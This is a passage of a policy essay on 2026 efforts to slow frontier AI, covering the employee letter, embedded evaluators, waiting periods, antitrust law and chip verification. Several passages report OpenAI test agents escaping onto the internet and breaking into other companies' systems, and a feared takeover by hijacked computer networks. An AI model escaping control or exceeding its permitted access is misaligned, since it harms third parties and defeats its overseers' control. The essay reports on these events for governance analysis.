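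The signers would also need someone they trusted to keep their names secret until the threshold was met, since an employer might dismiss them or move them off important projects. After that, it would be easy to see who had complied, but signers would be tempted to stay, because many researchers own shares in their companies and those who stayed would become more valuable as others left.

A walkout would also become less effective as AI takes over more of the work. In June, Anthropic still regarded choosing which problems to pursue and which results to trust as a human strength, so losing the people who make those choices would hurt the company. But it also reported that Claude had begun to improve at such judgements. When Anthropic showed its models sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, the best model of April 2026 proposed a better next step 64 percent of the time, up from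 51 percent for the best model of the previous November.

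## July to December 2026: the call to slow frontier AI and what companies did

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for the means to slow down AI development. Less than two months earlier, Anthropic had said it expected to slow down if its rivals did, and the letter's signatories included employees of those rivals. The letter had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 a day later.

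The signers' one request was that the US government support international work on the technical means and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow everyone down together.

The letter was a request for an assurance mechanism, not a conditional commitment. Its signers did not ask anyone to slow down immediately, and they did not say what should trigger a slowdown or how long it should last. None of them promised to do anything.

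Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text, quotes Andrew Trask's count from the first evening. Trask took the companies' staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

A much larger share of senior people signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Elon Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was the only conspicuous absence. The same uneven support would be a problem for the researchers' walkout proposed in May, which needs enough signatures at each company.

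Unlike most signers of the 2023 pause letter, the signers of the 2026 call built large models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their request. OpenAI supported a joint slowdown but did not offer to begin one. It said that the world might at some point need to pace AI, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government alongside other laboratories.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of human extinction from AI, thought the letter was too soft. He complained that "address emerging risks" could mean either fixing models that break out of their test environments today or preventing machines from replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought this was deliberate and right, because it let people who disagreed about the danger sign the letter. Karnofsky had defended if-then commitments on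 similar grounds. But an if-then commitment specifies its trigger, whereas the signers of this letter have yet to settle their disagreement about the danger.

The letter came a week after OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into other companies' systems. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He also told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new capabilities. So OpenAI stopped some work without waiting for a rival, but it was responding to an accident rather than keeping a promise.

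### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of AI capability now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. His second was the OpenAI incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, more capable but just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He added that less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

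Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He wrote that studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which differ in whose consent they need.

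| Step | What it involves | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors check a company's safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models | Each company alone |
| Coordination among democracies | Frontier developers adopt common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | The companies, with government support |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones | Rival states |

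Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately and called on governments to require the same of other companies. Amodei said some useful kinds of coordination among companies were legally difficult. The difficulty comes from competition law. He did not insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

Putting the evaluators first makes sense because companies cannot rely on a limit they cannot check, and placing inspectors takes time. Many arms agreements failed because the parties could not check compliance. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks. The step also resembles the opening move in Osgood's method, since Anthropic announced a modest measure, made it open to checking and did not wait for anyone else.

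The call to slow down got a friendlier response than might have been expected. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all backed it. Their support showed that the heads of four rival developers would say publicly that slowing was a good idea, but by Aumann's argument it showed less about what they would do.

Amodei needed the government for the later steps, but it was less receptive. On 14 September President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

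### The one promise a rival matched

Altman went beyond general support within hours of Amodei's essay, pledging that OpenAI would match its rival Anthropic by giving independent evaluators "employee-like access". Both companies had put some arrangement in place by the end of November.

Anthropic began first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. It was also using SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and was in early talks with others. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR staff received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

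OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour.

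Apollo, like METR at Anthropic, sent six people, so the two arrangements are easy to compare.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months |
| What they can examine | Much of what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues | Approved staff, with OpenAI involved before any substantive talk with others |
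| What they can publish | Their own findings, without a company veto | Two reports, using what staff tell them only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, though not because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's other arrangements are even narrower. Transluce has access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, says this is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce's staff can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they cannot publish anything about it. They can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI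 Foundation's board, and Transluce takes no payment.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She values talking to employees because they can tell outsiders what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

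That reply is partly fair, since these are pilots and Transluce and OpenAI intend a broader assessment in early 2027. But the pilots do not yet fulfill Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), though he was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible assessors without being forced to.

### What the evaluators could tell everyone else

Anthropic's arrangement also has limits, though they have loosened. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older, stricter terms. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it redacted nothing.

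On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report to come from its deeper access. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, although three weeks earlier it had described only narrow categories that it could redact.

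Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off in a commercial setting, because the evidence that would best show a rival how fast Anthropic is moving would also help the rival move faster. Embedded evaluators ease the problem by seeing the evidence and publishing only their conclusions. METR could also tell readers that it had been unable to print the evidence and how far its conclusions depended on it.

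How useful all this is to a rival deciding whether to slow down depends on whether the rival trusts METR. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is the closest thing so far to the shared auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. However, it can only assess and publish, and cannot trigger a joint pause.

The restriction on Transluce is more serious for pacing. A company can build models far more advanced than the ones it sells, so a promise to slow down has to cover the models it does not release. If evaluators cannot publish anything about those models, they have no way to confirm publicly that the company has kept its promise.

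### The White House Accord

On 29 September, between Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilots, the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

The administration set deadlines for this in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

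A common date keeps the companies from waiting for each other to go first. It also brings in SpaceX, whose staff were missing from the July letter. But these deadlines concern how companies check their own safety and don't limit how fast they build. The auditors will also be in place a month before the standards they might apply.

The Accord may also have made Altman's stronger pledge easier to forget. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its four pilots as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention the pledge of 12 September. The pilots appear to comply with the Accord, which does not require external evaluators to have employee-like access. Unless someone tracks both commitments, a weak promise shared by everyone can replace a stronger one made by a few.

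### Six weeks, 14 days and 60 to 90 days

Evaluators let outsiders see how fast a company is moving. On 30 November, Amodei addressed that speed directly in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He announced several measures that Anthropic was taking alone and outlined a law that would bind everyone.

Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage of building one) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) than it had at the time. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he would extend the delay if necessary and that Anthropic had paused some model launches.

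The other new measure is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. It addresses the loop that worries him most, in which models help build stronger models before people have understood the existing ones.

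He wants the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk. States could mostly go further than the federal rules, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm.

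Anthropic's own wait is between about a sixth and a quarter of the one Amodei thinks everybody should observe. The gap roughly measures how much he believes competition shortens the wait. Conditional commitments are meant for a company like this, which thinks 60 days is right but can wait only 14 if it acts alone. It could promise 14 days unconditionally and 60 once the other frontier developers had promised the same, although competition law may prevent this.

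How much the measures slow AI is a separate matter. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which models how fast AI will automate its own development, put numbers on each of them. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these median estimates for the waiting periods:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
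|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates for the longer wait are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. All the figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a wait delays the full automation of AI research by at most about the length of the wait, and delays the white-collar milestone by more than that, probably because the wait recurs with each new model.

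By contrast, the forecasters estimate that the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Other research continues during the delay, so most of the six weeks is not lost. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both claims could be right, because he was describing Anthropic's place in the race, while the forecasters were estimating when dangerous capabilities would arrive.

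If six weeks without pretraining sets Anthropic back only days, the delay is weak evidence to rivals that Anthropic does not mean to race, because a company that did could accept the same delay. The delay is better evidence if it makes Anthropic lose customers or its lead, which the forecasters' model does not measure.

### Critics who want a stop

Most early criticism was that the steps were far too small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the decisive level of capability, in which case six 14-day waits would add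 up to 12 weeks.

Lifland welcomed the waiting periods, the evaluators and the power to block dangerous models, but disagreed with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he says little about agreements with other countries in his second essay. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risks very small requires slowing down for many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it wants companies to pause research soon and governments to negotiate. It also prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research to rules that block models lacking safety evidence, since nobody yet knows how to judge that evidence reliably.

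Amodei answered that stopping or pausing is "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a minimal if-then commitment, since it specifies no test and leaves the judgment to Anthropic alone.

It is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's expectation in June that it would "slow down or temporarily pause" if its rivals verifiably did. If he thinks a pause is only infeasible, verification could change his mind. If he thinks it is undesirable because AI will cure diseases and can be made safe, a rival's offer to pause might not persuade him, and Anthropic's expectation is more reliable as a promise to slow down than as a promise to stop.

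### Leading by example

Amodei has a theory, which he calls the "Race to the Top", of how one company can change the others without any agreement. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and some people choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

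If this works, a company that holds back alone gains recruits instead of only losing ground to its rivals, and rivals that don't follow find it harder to hire. A company could then hold back without requiring others to do the same. The theory is strongest for visible practices that researchers care about and companies can easily adopt. It is weakest for a long delay, which could hurt a company more than better recruiting would help it, and which recruits at a rival might not want their own employer to copy.

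What happened with outside evaluators fits this fairly well. Anthropic moved alone, Altman promised to match it the same day, and OpenAI delivered something weaker two months later. But Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain OpenAI's move, because OpenAI also had to answer for its own incident in July, and the White House had asked for outside evaluators in the meantime. The July incident alone might have led to pilots like these.

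Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that setting an example influences other companies, but sees a drawback. Amodei admits that it works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore races to set an example, and its rivals copy the racing too. Amodei also concedes that a company further back can still set an example, though a less powerful one. If so, leading by example is a weaker reason to stay in front than it first appears. Mowshowitz has a smaller doubt about the evidence from recruits, who may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear.

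### Did the November threshold activate Anthropic's promises about rivals?

Between the two essays, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy. The statement appeared in an amended filing on 10 November for its share offering. Anthropic based it on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

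In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The threshold is part of the policy's definition of a "highly capable" model, and two of the company's three promises about competitors depend on that definition. The definition also covers expected acceleration, so on a natural reading the statement of 10 November removes one reason those two promises had not applied.

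It does not make either promise binding, because each also requires evidence about other companies. Anthropic promised to delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a highly capable model, but Amodei's remark that American developers are seldom more than a few months apart suggests that one would. Anthropic also promised to match its close competitors' safety if it had strong evidence that all of them could show they had contained the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in July, and its first embedded assessments had barely begun, so Anthropic could hardly claim to have that evidence about OpenAI, let alone about all its close competitors. The remaining promise, to try to match a rival's better safeguard, never depended on the threshold.

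The training delay looks much like what the first of these promises would have required, since Anthropic held back a model until its security and alignment improved. Amodei presented the delay as a voluntary choice. Rivals cannot count on another delay, and Anthropic still decides whether its promises apply.

The embedded evaluators could eventually change that. If METR or another assessor could report on highly capable models at every frontier developer, Anthropic would find it harder to say it lacked the information, and its promise to match careful competitors might start to constrain it.

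## 2025 and 2026: whether competing AI companies may lawfully agree to slow down

Anthropic could offer to wait 60 days before using each new frontier model for research, provided its rivals promised the same. In the theory of conditional promises, the offer would put Anthropic at little disadvantage, because it lapses if nobody accepts. But under American competition law, the offer and a rival's acceptance could be evidence of an illegal conspiracy.

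Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts strike down only the unreasonable ones. They judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", whatever the companies' reasons for making them.

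Courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal per se. If oil companies agree to pump less, customers pay more, whatever the companies' motives. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could see a joint AI pause the same way, since rivals would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

It may not help the companies much to reply that a pause would delay only new models and leave existing ones on sale, because the US government sued the carmakers in 1969 over an alleged agreement to delay new technology. A better reply is that courts usually condemn a practice outright only when they know it well, and no court has yet judged an AI pause. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se. It still weighed the benefits of a limit on televised college football,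 because a sports league cannot exist unless rivals agree on some things, but it struck the limit down. AI companies would find it harder to argue that a court should weigh the benefits of a pause on these grounds, since they can build models without agreeing on anything.

### Safety as a defence

Even under the rule of reason, a court might not consider arguments about safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that such bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under that ruling, a defendant may argue that an agreement helps competition, but not that competition itself is bad for the public. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court said that anyone who wants an exception for other social aims should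 ask Congress.

Courts have been more willing to allow agreements on safety standards. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court acknowledged that an agreement on a product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make certain products. It said such standards can still help competition if they rest on expert judgement and the process keeps out members with a commercial interest in the result. The defendant lost because it and other makers of steel conduit had packed a meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the electrical code.

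A rule that no company releases a model until it passes tests set by independent experts looks like a product standard, while an agreed six-month pause in training large models looks like an output limit. Companies that want to slow down together therefore have a legal reason to tie the delay to a test, which would also give them a criterion for resuming.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards AI because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not parties to any sale. This second point could also count against the companies, since courts usually look for benefits to customers in the market where competition has suffered.

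### Five ways to pause

The legal risk depends mainly on whether rivals have agreed to anything.

| Design | Where a court might find an agreement | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| One company pauses alone | Nowhere | Very low |
| Companies make public promises that happen to match | In the announcements, if they read like an offer and an acceptance | Low, but higher if each promise depends on the others |
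| Rivals sign a mutual pause | In the contract | Highest |
| A shared auditor's finding stops everyone | In separate contracts that work together | High, but easier to defend |
| A statute requires the pause | Nowhere, since each company is obeying the law | Very low |

Companies may watch each other and act alike without breaking Section 1. But a company can face charges for publicly inviting a rival to collude, even if the rival doesn't accept. In 2004 Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, told investors on a conference call that it would stop its price war if its only rival left Valassis's customers alone, and would otherwise resume it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Valassis with inviting collusion, without claiming that the rival had accepted, and the company settled in 2006.

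Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down if its rivals verifiably did has the same conditional form. It is easier to defend because Anthropic was addressing governments and the public about a danger, not offering to stop cutting prices. An unconditional promise would be safer still. Anthropic described its six-week training delay and its 14-day wait as its own decisions. It proposed the longest wait, of 60 to 90 days, as a law, which keeps that wait out of any agreement between rivals.

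A signed pause carries the most legal risk because the contract proves the agreement. Felstead points out that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defection that make a pause effective also establish the existence and terms of an agreement that may be illegal. Brazil's competition authority targeted these features first in the soy case, when it ordered the traders to stop auditing and sharing information.

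The coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023 includes a shared auditor. Each developer would sign a contract with the auditor but not with its rivals. Felstead finds this more defensible than a mutual contract, but notes that one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. In 2000 a US federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that several toy makers had in effect agreed with each other through separate contracts of this kind with Toys "R" Us. The retailer had persuaded them in the 1990s to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs. None wanted to give up those sales alone, so the retailer assured each of them that the others were doing the same. Those assurances made the joint restraint possible and also helped to prove the conspiracy.

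METR's current work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI carries much less legal risk, because it can publish its findings but cannot stop either company. An auditor would also have a stronger legal case if it set its tests in advance, chose them without letting the companies vote on them, and kept each company's secrets from the others.

Government encouragement does not shield an agreement from antitrust law the way a statute can. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend their scheme to support gasoline prices by arguing that officials had known about it and gone along with it. By the same reasoning, President Trump's signature on the White House Accord would not protect a slowdown that the companies added to it themselves.

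### How much the uncertainty deters

A company may refuse a joint pause even if it expects to win in court. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials approve of the agreement. In the earlier signing example, joint restraint was worth 2 more to each company than joint adoption. Suppose a court would put a company's share of the harm to customers at 5. The company would then owe 15 in damages, so if it thinks its chance of losing in court is above about 13 percent, it does better to keep racing, even if it is certain that its rival would sign.

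This concern predates the slowdown debate. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes Anthropic's 2024 request to the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. He argues that the possibility of a case may deter companies even if their fears are unfounded.

Other lawyers, such as Evan Miller of the law firm V&E, see more room for cooperation. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that several existing routes offer companies different degrees of protection and oversight, and that the debate over a waiver has understated them. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share safety information. Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models that year. The disagreement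 is partly about what the companies want to do, since a pause would limit how fast each of them can build and sharing test methods would not.

### The subscribers' suit

The first lawsuit over an AI slowdown came six days after Amodei's September essay. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers to those services in the United States. They claim that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

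The plaintiffs' evidence consists largely of public statements. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day he published it. Musk replied, "Dario is right" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began to take shape months earlier (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*).

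Those replies look more like agreement with an opinion than a contract. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that to get past the first stage of a case, plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not merely that competitors acted alike. The only specific promise in Altman's reply was about evaluators, and it does not limit anyone's output. Amodei had also written that rivals needed the government's permission to discuss some of these matters, which he would be unlikely to publish if he were conspiring with them. The suit would be much stronger if the plaintiffs could document private talks about the pace of development.

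Subscribers would also have to show that they lost something. By 18 September, no company had announced a slowdown under the alleged agreement. The plaintiffs can cite Anthropic's later training delay, though the company can answer that it decided alone.

The plaintiffs object to the companies deciding AI safety by private agreement, but not to their asking for regulation or even an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could "kill us all" if such agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. News outlets do not appear to have reported any ruling in the case by early December.

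### The request for a waiver

In the September essay, Amodei asked the US government to mediate between the companies "or at least enable" their discussions. He wrote that the government did not need to take part, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

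Both can be right, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since brought in evaluators without an exemption, but a joint limit on the rate of progress, which is part of Amodei's second step, is much riskier. His waiver might not cover such a limit either, since its wording lets companies discuss a limit but not adopt one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

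The reaction in Washington was mostly hostile. David Sacks wrote, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," according to The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He also disputed METR's independence, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Outside the government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they accept that safety talks should take place and propose a structure for them.

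The companies had some support in Congress. Gold (2026) reported that senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill.

The charge that big AI companies want a "moat" to keep newcomers out fits some of their proposals better than others. Expensive audits required of everyone could protect Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller rivals, but a pause that bound only its signers would give those rivals time to catch up. The cartel charge is harder to dismiss, since companies that paused together could save a great deal on training while still selling their existing models.

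Some options are narrower than a general exemption. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the Defense Production Act to let competing suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic under federal supervision, with a defence against antitrust claims. In an earlier article for Lawfare, Felstead suggested modelling a law on the exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. He also wanted the Justice Department and the FTC to say that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

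The two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors in the last weeks of the Biden administration, without replacing them. They have since begun work on new guidelines. In May, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security in them.

*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to release new capabilities more slowly for safety. One answer it offered was that no exemption is needed, because existing principles can already identify genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The experts also considered whether the agencies should give clearer guidance. Guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so guidance alone would leave the companies open to suits like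 the one in September.

### What Congress did about cigarette advertising

Congress received a similar request in 1969. American cigarette companies were spending heavily on television and radio advertising, much of which only moved smokers from one brand to another. Since 1967, federal regulators had required stations that broadcast the advertisements to give free time to anti-smoking messages. In July 1969, Joseph Cullman, the head of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the companies would all stop advertising on television and radio by September 1970 if Congress protected them from antitrust law.

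Congress instead banned the advertisements. President Nixon signed the law in April 1970, and it took effect on 2 January 1971. The ban covered every cigarette company, including any that might enter the market later, and the companies never received permission to agree among themselves. Almost 18 months passed between the companies' offer and the ban, which would be a long delay for AI.

Spending on cigarette advertising fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent between 1970 and 1971, depending on the measure, but recovered within a few years as the companies moved to magazines, billboards and promotions. In *Finessing the Political System* (1988), Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin concluded from the companies' share prices that investors had expected the ban to raise profits. Woodrow Eckard found in 1991 that the ban had weakened competition between the companies.

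The ban did not quickly reduce smoking either. Most of the free anti-smoking messages disappeared along with the advertisements, and cigarette consumption per adult rose slightly over the next two years. James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the messages had reduced smoking more than the advertisements had increased it.

So a company may ask to be restrained because restraint is profitable, and Ferguson has reason to question its motives for asking. AI companies would find it harder to profit in this way. The cigarette ban kept every competitor from advertising on television, but during an American pause Chinese developers could still improve their models and take customers.

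### Europe has no waiver to give

An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe, where EU competition law covers agreements that affect European customers even if American companies make them. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty expressly forbids agreements that limit "technical development", and the European Commission relied on this rule when it fined the German carmakers in 2021. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The companies would struggle to show that a joint pause meets the first condition unless they could persuade a court that safer models count as progress.

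Until 2004, companies could ask the Commission for an individual exemption. Now they must judge for themselves whether they qualify, and they risk a fine if they are wrong. Constantin notes that the only soft safe harbour the Commission has since created for standards among competitors covers sustainability. The Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions, as it did in 2020 when makers of generic medicines wanted to coordinate supplies for hospitals. By Constantin's account, nobody had asked it to clear AI safety talks by the time Amodei published his essay.

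European courts have sometimes accepted aims that American courts would not. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's highest court let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule protected the proper practice of law. But in the *European Superleague* case of 2023, the court said this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition, and a regulator could easily describe a joint pause that way. A pause that American law imposed on each company separately would be much safer in Europe too, because the companies would not have agreed to anything.

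## 2023 to 2026: how a slowdown between countries could be checked and ended

An American law could slow every American developer without the developers having to agree among themselves, but Chinese developers could carry on. Restraining both would take a deal between governments that do not trust each other, so each would need to check what the other was doing. Most proposals start with counting chips, because training a frontier model takes a great many of them.

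Training a model takes a huge amount of arithmetic because its billions of internal numbers must be adjusted over and over. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An H100, a common AI chip from the American company Nvidia, can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second when it runs well. At that rate, one H100 would need about 95 years to train DeepSeek-V3, and 1,000 would need about five weeks. Those 1,000 chips have to exchange results constantly, so they need fast cables and usually share a building that draws a lot of power.

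Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find.

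### Five ways to check

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a basic design for checking how developers train AI models. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a log of the training run. Inspectors would rerun parts of the logged training to confirm that it produced the saved model. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could collect thousands of them in secret.

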